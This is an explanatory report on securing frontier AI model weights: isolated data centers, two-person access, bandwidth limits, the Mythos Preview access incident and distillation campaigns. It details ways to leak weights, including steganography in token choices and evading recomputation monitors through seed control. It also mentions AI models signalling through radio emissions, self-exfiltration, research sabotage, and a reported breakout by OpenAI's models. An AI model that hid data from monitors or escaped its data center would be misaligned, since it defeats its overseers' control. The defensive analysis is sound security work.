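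The number of controls in a standard is a poor guide to how demanding it is. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, and RAND thinks developers could implement them in six to 12 months. The SL5 draft covers only measures that take years to plan, such as those involving buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to also adopt most of the controls in existing high-security government standards.

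The developer's main network has no connection to any outside network. Inside it are smaller isolated networks, called Weight Enclaves, for the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Despite the name, these are separate groups of machines, not the enclaves of confidential computing. Some of the most relevant controls are:

| Control | NIST's general requirement | What the SL5 draft adds |
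|---|---|---|
| AC-4 | Control where information may flow | Outside data waits in a physically separate area until it passes screening |
| CM-7(5) | Run only listed software | Code needs testing and a signature to run in a Weight Enclave, and nobody may program there interactively |
| IA-3 | Identify devices before they connect | AI chips authenticate one another without trusting the host computer |
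| SC-7 | Control connections at the network's edge | No external connections |
| SC-49 | Use hardware to separate security domains | The AI chip, not the host, determines which of its memory the host can read |
| PE-2(3) | Restrict unescorted access to the building | Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times |

Research is harder to isolate than inference because researchers keep writing new code. The draft lets AI models write and run experiments in confined environments on the main network, outside the Weight Enclaves, even if nobody has fully reviewed the code. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows any theft from the Weight Enclaves.

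The building also has to block other routes. Its secure areas follow the construction rules for rooms where US agencies handle highly classified intelligence, with no wireless devices and generally no windows. Racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced AI model could send messages by deliberately varying these signals.

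### Chips and combinations of permitted operations

The draft requires an AI chip to protect itself even if an attacker controls the host, to resist tampering wherever it handles unencrypted data, and to encrypt what it sends to other AI chips. Current chips don't meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a CPU enclave to isolate their memory, and that commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

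An attacker might also combine permitted operations to steal data. For example, a chip might accept one signed program that copies a block of memory and another that sends a block of results to the host. Both are necessary for normal work, but a hijacked host could use the first to copy part of the weights into the results area and the second to send them out, all with valid signatures.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC demonstrated. Or engineers could combine many operations into a few larger programs and verify that none of these can leak data, alone or in combination. Both should be easier in an SIDC, where the software is fixed and engineers know the sequence in advance, than in a research cluster, where the sequence changes every day.

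Developers can't add the hardware features later, so they have to agree on them with chip companies before the design is final, years before the chips arrive.

### Questions the standard leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough. They model the draft's vetting on government clearances, with detailed disclosure forms, interviews and continuing monitoring, but a company can't search government records as an intelligence agency can. It may need classified contracts or new laws to get the government's help with those searches.

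They also doubt that current methods can reliably detect poisoned training data or malicious prompts. This is a serious weakness because even an otherwise isolated network must accept outside data to train a useful model.

For connections between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one won't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure this is enough to protect against a state. Weight Enclaves in different buildings can't have direct network connections, so large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical media. That may make it infeasible to train a model across distant sites.

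An auditor should be most concerned about who certifies the building, which under the draft is the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager. An appendix raises the question of whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The draft requires tamper-evident logs of the checks on AI chips, but those logs wouldn't show a second cable or a badly built wall.

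The draft has no measures specifically against misaligned AI models that try to copy themselves out of the data center or sabotage research. Thiergart and colleagues note that defenses against states overlap heavily with defenses against such models, and they plan to address the problem more directly in later versions. That work seems urgent, since OpenAI's models broke out four months after the draft appeared.

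The task force has continued to develop the building requirements. NIST (2026) lists a July workshop talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on AI705, an overlay that adapts the government's rules for secure rooms to frontier AI data centers.

### Whether developers would accept the restrictions

RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make an SIDC unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design may suit emergency response poorly if operators adopt Comer and Young's preference for intermittent service, because a late answer could be useless.

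The restrictions would especially hamper AI agents, which search the web, run programs and act on the results. If an agent needs 50 outside actions to finish a task and the one-way links add two minutes to each, the links would delay the task by 100 minutes. The operator could put the tools inside the building, but each tool would add software to verify, and a stored copy of the web would soon be out of date.

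Commercial developers also compete on how quickly they release new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that achieving SL5 while staying productive and competitive would take unprecedented coordination. It also predicts that, by default, AI will automate much of AI research before any developer reaches SL5. Senior security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft standard, but Thiergart and colleagues state that these officials don't necessarily endorse all of it.

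The main argument for starting anyway is that buildings and chips take years to produce. The think tank IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that the AI data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program that would give the US government and companies the option of SL5 protection if it becomes strategically important. A developer could support that program without agreeing to work under SL5 restrictions now.

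Comer and Young are more optimistic, and report that designers can reconcile security with what users need. That seems plausible for an agency that sends documents to a fixed model and can wait for the answers, but less so for a company whose researchers change the model every day. Thiergart and colleagues expect a frontier model's value to come increasingly from research inside the company, which would make internal research the most important setting to isolate as well as the hardest.

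A developer could begin with one SIDC for one especially dangerous model and keep its other models in ordinary data centers. The developer would then have to control every other copy of that model's weights, including training checkpoints, because a thief who found one would have no reason to attack the SIDC. In a talk called *Security*, the task force's director said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops.

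## Anthropic's limits on copying weights: two-person approval and outgoing bandwidth

A developer that sells its model to the public can't run everything in an isolated building like the one RAND proposes, but it can make the weights harder to reach and slower to copy. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed them. ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's own scale and is separate from RAND's SL3.

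Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Most follow practices established elsewhere, but one that Anthropic considers more unusual and experimental limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

### Two people for each access

Suppose Ben, an engineer, needs to inspect a damaged weight file. He has to authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification, and get a second person to authorize the request at that moment. His access expires automatically. An intruder who takes over Ben's account would also have to deceive or compromise the second person. Because nobody needs permanent access, security staff have fewer open sessions to watch.

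Anthropic had outlined this system in October 2024. It also planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, much as Nevo suggested, and to plant fake weight files that would reveal an intruder who opened them.

The rule also reduces the risk from dishonest employees. If each of *n* people is honest with a probability of 98 percent, as in Nevo's example, the chance that at least two are dishonest is

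1 − 0.98^n − n × 0.02 × 0.98^(n−1)

| People who can request or approve access | Chance that at least one is dishonest | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% | 0.7% |

With 20 people, a second approver cuts the risk by more than four-fifths. But this calculation assumes that employees act independently, which colluding insiders don't. A spy agency that has recruited Ben may ask him which colleague to approach next, and a friend may approve his request without reading it. A developer could have software pick the approver at random. If Ben had one accomplice among 19 colleagues, the software would pick that person about 5 percent of the time, and each refused request would leave a record for an auditor.

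Someone who can change the approval software may be able to bypass approval. Anthropic therefore requires signed changes, designated owners and, in some cases, additional reviews for code that controls security infrastructure. It uses Claude to help review routine changes.

### Which programs may run

Malicious software on Ben's laptop could wait until he has access and then act in his name. Anthropic reduces this risk with binary allowlisting, which prevents unapproved programs from running on a device, even if Ben clicks on them.

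Anthropic says that allowing only approved programs to run blocks less sophisticated malware, but an attacker can still exploit a flaw in an approved program. If the list includes a general tool such as Python, the attacker may also be able to use it to run a harmful script without installing anything new. The control applies to employees' devices, so the servers that process the weights need their own restrictions, such as the attested images used in confidential inference.

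### The attackers Anthropic excludes

Anthropic intends ASL-3 to stop most theft attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and states running broad, untargeted campaigns. The standard excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to what these attackers could already do.

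It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as people who have continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The exclusion was narrower until May 14, 2025, about a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Before then, according to Anthropic's record of changes, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Ben can request access, so the claim no longer covers him. The two-person rule should still make it harder for him to steal the weights, but Anthropic doesn't promise that ASL-3 would stop him.

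Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also says developers would probably need security close to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but this is an industry-wide recommendation that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzes the February rewrite that introduced this approach, notes that Anthropic kept its existing protections but dropped a commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet the required ones.

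Anthropic has also begun "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees. The logs could help expose insiders who collude by approving each other's requests, since their activity may still leave an unusual pattern.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from the technology site The Next Web, covers the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's regular risk reports, which describes a security incident. Anthropic says it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody took model weights. This isn't evidence that the limits on copying protected the weights.

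### How long a copy takes

Weights are huge, and a limit on outgoing traffic makes their size an obstacle for the thief. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is 8 trillion bits long:

- at 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours;
- at 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The first gives a security team less than a night to notice the intruder, while the second gives it three months, even if the intruder controls everything inside the network except the bandwidth limit.

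Anthropic called its first limits "preliminary" and did not say what rate they allowed. It hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights without being noticed first. Work on the limits had already required Anthropic to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect intruders. Anthropic also considered the limits a step toward completely disconnecting the weights from outside networks, if that became necessary.

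The bandwidth limit has to apply to the combined traffic from all exits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, the attacker could send out the whole model in 13 minutes.

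A thief can also shrink the file first. Quantizing the weights reduces the copying time in proportion:

| Bits per parameter | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | Through a million answer tokens per second, at 17 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 10.9 days |
| 8 | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 5.4 days |
| 4 | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 2.7 days |
| 2 | 33 minutes | 23 days | 1.4 days |

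A thief might accept the lower quality of a compressed copy. Rinberg and colleagues treat the weights as incompressible, so a developer using their estimates should base the calculation on the smallest version that would still be worth stealing. For example, if a 4-bit copy would be useful and the developer wants theft to take at least a year, the limit should be about 127 kilobits per second.

### Legitimate bulk transfers

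A bandwidth limit also slows the developer's own transfers. At 1 megabit per second, sending a new model to one data center would take as long as stealing it, so the developer needs a faster route for approved transfers, and a thief will look for that route. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its unfinished work.

A developer could make the fast route much less useful to a thief by allowing it to carry only encrypted weight files addressed to registered data centers. Servers there would still have to pass attestation before decrypting a file. Two people could approve each transfer, and a tamper-evident log could record the file's hash, size and destination. An auditor could then compare the total volume on the fast route with the volume of approved transfers and require an explanation for a difference of, say, 8 trillion bits.

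Customers' answers are harder to limit. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that services which stream answers add about 200 bytes of packaging to every token. A million tokens per second would need 1.6 gigabits per second, so even the 1-gigabit limit would interrupt normal service. The developer could cut the traffic to about 17 megabits per second by sending only token numbers out of the secure network and adding the packaging outside. But at that rate, shown in the table's last column, someone could still smuggle the model out in the answers in 5.4 days.

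### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who used all 17 bits of every token would produce gibberish, which simple filters could catch. A more careful intruder would use steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking data. Where the model could write either "contract" or "agreement" equally well, the intruder's software might choose "contract" to send a 0 and "agreement" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and recover the bits. At one hidden bit per token, a service producing a million tokens per second would leak the 8-bit model in 93 days.

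Rinberg and colleagues propose to detect this by recomputing answers on a separate server. One of the five researchers works at Anthropic. The method relies on the seed, a number from which the sampler derives its random choices. In many engines, the sampler picks the token *i* with the highest value of

logit(i) / T + g(i)

where T is a setting that controls how random the answers are, and g(i) is a random number derived from the seed. Anyone who knows the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen.

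The check has four steps:

1. **The gateway logs each exchange.** It records the prompt, the answer, the seed, and the versions of the model and code.
2. **An isolated server picks exchanges at random.** The intruder must not be able to predict which ones.
3. **The server recomputes the choices.** It reads the prompt and answer together in one pass, which is typically several times faster than writing the answer again.
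4. **The server scores each token.** The score estimates how likely an honest server was to pick that token with that seed.

Uncompromised servers don't always produce the same output, because GPUs round numbers differently under different loads. Suppose the model should choose "contract", which has a value of 7.31. If "agreement" has 7.30, rounding could easily reverse the two, so the check has to accept either word, but if "agreement" has 5.00, rounding is unlikely to explain why it was chosen. An intruder who wants to avoid detection must therefore send hidden bits mostly through choices between words with nearly equal values.

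The researchers sort tokens into three groups. A token with a high enough score is safe. A low-scoring token is suspicious if it is among the model's top choices before the random numbers are added, and dangerous if it isn't. With a cutoff at the top eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

They tested four models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, which makes the theft take at least 200 times as long. In the example above, 5.4 days would become about three years. The bound covers any method of hiding data in the tokens the check accepts, so a real thief would probably be slower.

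The result holds only if the log is complete, the checking server is honest, and the intruder does not control the seeds. An intruder who controlled the seeds could try one after another until the proper choice happened to be the token that carried the right bit, and the answer would then pass the check. The method also doesn't detect data hidden in the timing of answers, or distillation, in which the model's answers are genuine.

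Weights can also leak faster from a larger service. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same result to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. At about 0.1 hidden bits per token, an intruder who controlled every answer could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy an 8-trillion-bit model in under three days. A 200-fold slowdown therefore isn't enough for the largest services unless the developer also stops an intruder from controlling most of the servers.

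### False alarms over months of monitoring

Rinberg and colleagues give a false-alarm rate below 10⁻² in their abstract but 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower, in the body of the paper. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. Even at that rate, checking a million honest tokens per second would produce about 100 false alarms every second. Rinberg and colleagues let each developer decide how to combine the results and when to raise an alarm.

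In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest choice, an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. Within 250 responses, it went off for at least 98 percent of honest streams on every model. It never went off for one kind of attack, in which the intruder doesn't know the seed, because that intruder used only tokens near the top of the model's list. Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the earlier paper.

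Their alternative adds up weak evidence across responses. They first run trusted servers to estimate how often an honest response contains a mismatch too wide for rounding to explain easily. The monitor then starts with a score of 1 and, after each new response, multiplies it by

1 + λ (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts.

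Suppose q is 10 percent and λ is 5. A response with a wide mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and one without it halves the score. For honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If an attack raises the mismatch rate to 50 percent, each pair of responses multiplies the score by about 2.75, and it passes 200 after about 11 responses.

The researchers set the alarm to go off at a score of 200. By Ville's inequality, honest traffic has at most a 0.5 percent chance of reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. They allow another 0.5 percent for a bad estimate of the honest rate, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. The monitor combines seven such scores, each for a different width of mismatch.

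It caught every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can find the near-ties and change only those tokens. The table gives the results for the slowest and fastest of these attacks:

| Model | Slowest leak, bits per token | Caught within 250 responses | Fastest leak, bits per token | Caught within 250 responses |
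|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 5.6% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 | 0% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 | 0% | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models. Their honest servers produced more wide mismatches, which made it easier for the intruder to hide leaked data. At 0.03 bits per token, a service producing a million tokens per second would take about eight years to leak the 8-bit model. The 200,000-GPU cluster would take about a week, but it would also give the monitor far more responses to examine.

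The honest rates came from only 125 responses per model. A developer with millions of responses could estimate them more precisely and might catch slower leaks. It would have to re-estimate them whenever the model, the software or the mix of prompts changed, because the guarantee holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used to set the rates.

Keeping the seed secret from the inference server isn't easy, because the server needs random numbers to choose tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a trusted system could supply these numbers for one token at a time. The intruder would then have to commit to each token before learning which near-ties came next, but the two systems would have to communicate constantly.

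### Hashing everything at the edge of a cluster

These checks rely on a log written by the developer's own gateway. If an intruder or a dishonest developer sends out one answer and logs another, the logged answer will still pass recomputation. In April 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a proposal by Cankaya and colleagues for recording what actually crosses the wires. They designed it to verify international agreements on AI, so that a country or company couldn't hide what its cluster was computing, but the record would also help investigate theft.

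A device at the cluster's edge sends the auditor only hashes of the traffic, and the operator must produce the original data if challenged. A secure facility then recomputes the answers.

The operator and the auditor don't have to trust the same processor. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the auditor, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. When the device needs random values to overwrite packet fields that could hide data, the operator and the auditor each commit to a secret number before either reveals its own. The device then combines the two numbers, so neither side can choose the result.

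The operator has to store the originals for as long as the auditor may ask for them. The storage needed for output follows from the assumptions above:

| Service | Output tokens per second | Output per day, with packaging | Output for 90 days | Tokens alone, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example endpoint | 1 million | 17 terabytes | 1.6 petabytes | 0.2 terabytes |
| 200,000-GPU cluster | 400 million | 6.9 petabytes | 622 petabytes | 73 terabytes |

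Incoming prompts would add to these totals. The packaging is repetitive, so it should compress well, and an operator that could rebuild it exactly would need to store little more than the tokens. Cankaya and colleagues consider the storage cost negligible next to the cost of a modern data center. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has yet tested the complete design.

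Some hidden channels would remain. An operator could fake hardware failures and send a message through the points at which answers break off. At the failure rate Meta reported while training Llama 3, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. Each could carry about 13 bits, for a total of roughly a kilobit a day. An operator could send far more by hiding data in the answers, at up to 40 megabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want operators to make inference exactly repeatable, so that the facility could reject any mismatch. They cite DeepSeek's release of deterministic GPU code for its V4 model as a sign that this can work at scale.

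Hashing doesn't stop a theft in progress, since the auditor examines the data only after it has left. It also requires the operator to keep every customer's prompts and answers, so a service can't fully combine it with the deletion that Apple designed into Private Cloud Compute. A developer could shorten the storage period, but if a theft went unnoticed until that period ended, the auditor would have only hashes of deleted data.

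### Thefts smaller than the whole model

All these limits work because the weights are large, so they do little to protect small secrets, such as the key to a stolen backup. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit in about 8,500 tokens of answers, or a few long documents. The developer should therefore use different keys for backups and for serving, and keep the backup keys off any machine that handles customer requests.

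A smaller model is also easier to steal. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would take 33 hours to copy out at 1 megabit per second. If it ran on the same servers as the largest model, a bandwidth limit designed for the larger model would barely protect it. An intruder with enough computing time inside the network could also distill the large model into a small one and steal that.

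Part of a large model is worth less than the whole, because a thief can't run a model with most of its layers missing. A patient thief can collect the rest over time, but Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a model stolen over months or years may have lost its value by the time the theft is complete. That is reasonable if the thief is a commercial rival, but less so if the thief wants a weapon, for the reason Nevo gave.

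A developer can interrupt a slow theft by replacing the model and removing the old weights from every connected server. If recomputation stretched the theft to three years and the developer replaced the model after six months, the thief would have about a sixth of the old weights. The thief would then have to start again with the new model, unless an old checkpoint was still accessible.

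## Claude Mythos Preview and bulk accounts: valid credentials in the wrong hands

Limits on copying weights don't stop someone with a working login from using the model. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from the public, with help from a contractor's existing access. In distillation campaigns that began by late 2024, Chinese AI companies queried American models through thousands of accounts with valid keys. The published evidence doesn't suggest that anyone broke the encryption in either case.

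### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to The Next Web, the company withheld the model from general release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of organizations so they could fix their own software first. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* lists Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among them.

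Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that other people were using the model too. Other outlets relayed its account, which gives roughly this sequence:

1. **Hackers stole data from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI companies with human feedback.** According to Fortune (2026), the data revealed some of Anthropic's past practices.
2. **A group guessed the model's address.** The members belonged to a private online forum that collects information about unreleased models. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* says they knew how Anthropic formatted the addresses of its other models.
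3. **A contractor's access got them in.** One member worked for a company under contract to Anthropic. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) puts their entry on the day of the announcement.
4. **They used the model regularly but quietly.** They gave it simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.
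5. **Somebody told Bloomberg.** The source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The group still had access when Bloomberg published.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but the explanation of how they got in depends mainly on an anonymous source.

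### What the contractor's login allowed

The most important unanswered question is what the contractor had permission to do. There are at least three possibilities, and each would need a different remedy:

- The contractor could use Mythos for work and let friends share the login. Anthropic would then need credentials that are harder to share.
- The contractor could use other Anthropic models, and the server accepted the same login for Mythos without checking whether it covered that model. This would be an authorization mistake.
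- The vendor's staff all used one shared key, so the server couldn't distinguish among them. Each person would then need a separate credential.

The guessed address fits the second explanation best, because someone with permission to use Mythos would presumably have known it. A model's address is hard to keep secret, since it appears in settings files and logs. If the server had denied requests by default, as Amazon's authorization engine does, guessing the address would not have given the group access.

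The reports also don't say how many people used the model, how many requests they sent, or when Anthropic ended their access. Tom's Hardware adds that the group may have reached other unreleased models. The reports describe people sending requests, not copying weights, so Anthropic could still revoke their access.

Anthropic's monitoring had probably missed the group, because the company was responding to a report and the access was two weeks old. A filter for cyberattacks is not designed to stop a request for a website. Comparing a list of the individuals allowed to use Mythos with the people actually using it could have exposed the group on the first day. This comparison is easy to automate, but it requires the vendor to identify each user to Anthropic.

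### Distillation through 24,000 accounts

Unlike the Mythos group, which was small and wanted to use one model, a distiller wants millions of answers to train a rival model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking it to the accounts |
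|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

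Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The laboratories used proxy services, which resell access from accounts they control. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Usage limits on each account wouldn't have caught much of this. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, or 11 a day if the campaign had lasted two months. Use was uneven, however. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each. The total was also small compared with ordinary traffic. At 1,000 tokens per answer, a service producing a million tokens per second would generate the same amount of text in about four and a half hours.

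The individual prompts didn't look suspicious either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might send something similar. The distillers stood out because they sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

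Looking for groups of accounts matters because most accounts are honest. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, including 24,000 that belong to distillers. A detector that judges each account separately flags 90 percent of the distillers and 1 percent of everyone else:

- distillers flagged: 24,000 × 0.9 = 21,600;
- honest customers flagged: 9,976,000 × 0.01 ≈ 99,800.

More than four in five of the flagged accounts would be innocent. A shared credit card or similar request timing across accounts can separate the innocent accounts from the rest much better than any single prompt.

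None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the disclosure. Anthropic published totals and conclusions but not the underlying metadata, so outsiders can't check its attributions. It also has an interest in the outcome, because these laboratories compete with it and it uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms in some cases, which would help corroborate its findings if the partners published what they saw.

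### The six companies in the September warning

In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios similarly accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract American models' abilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a longer warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three laboratories Anthropic had named. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

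The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used gray-market proxies, known as "transfer stations", to hide where requests came from. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. Because they spread the traffic across several developers, cloud companies and resellers, no single provider could see the whole campaign. The agencies therefore want providers to compare their records.

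Some details in the warning are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, months after R1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI offers for free, so using it required no evasion. These errors don't undermine the general finding, which agrees with Anthropic's, but the warning is weak evidence about which American models were used to train which Chinese ones.

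Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs the agencies want providers to watch for:

- use around the clock, without the pauses of a human working day;
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately;
- an unusual balance between subscription and API use;
- pools of accounts that behave in a coordinated way;
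- sudden changes in the metadata that identifies a user.

An honest company that runs automated agents overnight would show the first sign and perhaps the second. Mistaking it for a distiller matters because the agencies also recommend secret countermeasures, in which a provider subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers or sends their requests to a weaker model. The company could then pay for one model and receive another. A developer that lets customers verify its model, for example with Tinfoil's signed commitments to the weights, couldn't switch models unnoticed. It would have to refuse the requests openly or tell customers in advance that it may change their answers. The agencies also say distillers already test the quality of what they receive, so they may notice the deception sooner than honest customers do.

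### Possession, identity and purpose

The two cases involve different failures because a provider can check different facts about a request:

| Check | What it can establish | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid key | The sender can use a secret the provider issued | Anyone who stole, borrowed or rented the key |
| Verified identity | A known person or company is responsible for the account | A front company, a reseller, or a real customer acting for somebody else |
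| Purpose of use | The requests so far are consistent with the declared purpose | Harmless requests that add up to something harmful |

The first check is the easiest to get right, and engineers could plausibly prove its software correct. The second depends on company registers, identity documents and the people who inspect them, so a proof about the software can't show that a passport is genuine.

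Purpose is even harder to verify, because a security team testing its own mail server and a criminal attacking the same server may send identical requests. The provider can ask for more evidence, such as proof that the customer controls the server. But a distiller who asks for help with data analysis describes the request truthfully and hides only the plan to train another model on the answer.

### Long-lived keys and machine-bound tokens

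An ordinary API key may keep working for months or years, no matter who holds it. A short-lived token limits the damage if it is stolen. If a thief copies a key and nobody notices for 30 days, the thief has 720 hours of access, compared with at most one hour for a token that expires after an hour.

But programs need a way to obtain new tokens, and a thief may steal that too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defense think tank RUSI, describes how attackers in August 2025 stole tokens belonging to an AI chatbot called Drift. These included refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The attackers used them to take large volumes of customer data from Salesforce, and searched the data for more passwords and keys.

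A stronger design binds each token to one machine. The machine creates a private key, *sk*, inside a security chip, and gives the provider the matching public key, *pk*. The provider then issues a token that names the key, and the machine signs every request:

- token = SIGN(provider's key, customer ‖ model ‖ expiry ‖ HASH(pk))
- proof = SIGN(sk, time ‖ HASH(request))

The gateway accepts the request only if both signatures are valid, the token hasn't expired, and the token names the requested model. As with WireGuard's tunnel keys, copying what travels over the network isn't enough to impersonate the machine.

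| Event | Long-lived API key | One-hour token | One-hour token bound to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer publishes it by mistake | Works until somebody cancels it | Works for up to an hour | Doesn't work on other machines |
| Malware infects the machine | Thief can use it anywhere | Thief may be able to renew it | Thief must send requests through the infected machine |
| A contractor lends it to friends | Friends can use it freely | Contractor must keep sending new tokens | Friends must go through the contractor's machine |
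| A reseller serves banned customers | Works | Works | Works, because the reseller's machine sends the requests |

Machine-bound tokens are worth adopting against leaks and theft, and they would have made the Mythos access harder to share. They do almost nothing about transfer stations, because the operators are the registered customers and want to pass requests along. In the Mythos case, checking whether the login was authorized for the requested model would have stopped the group if its login covered only Anthropic's other models.

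### Vetted access for cyber and biology models

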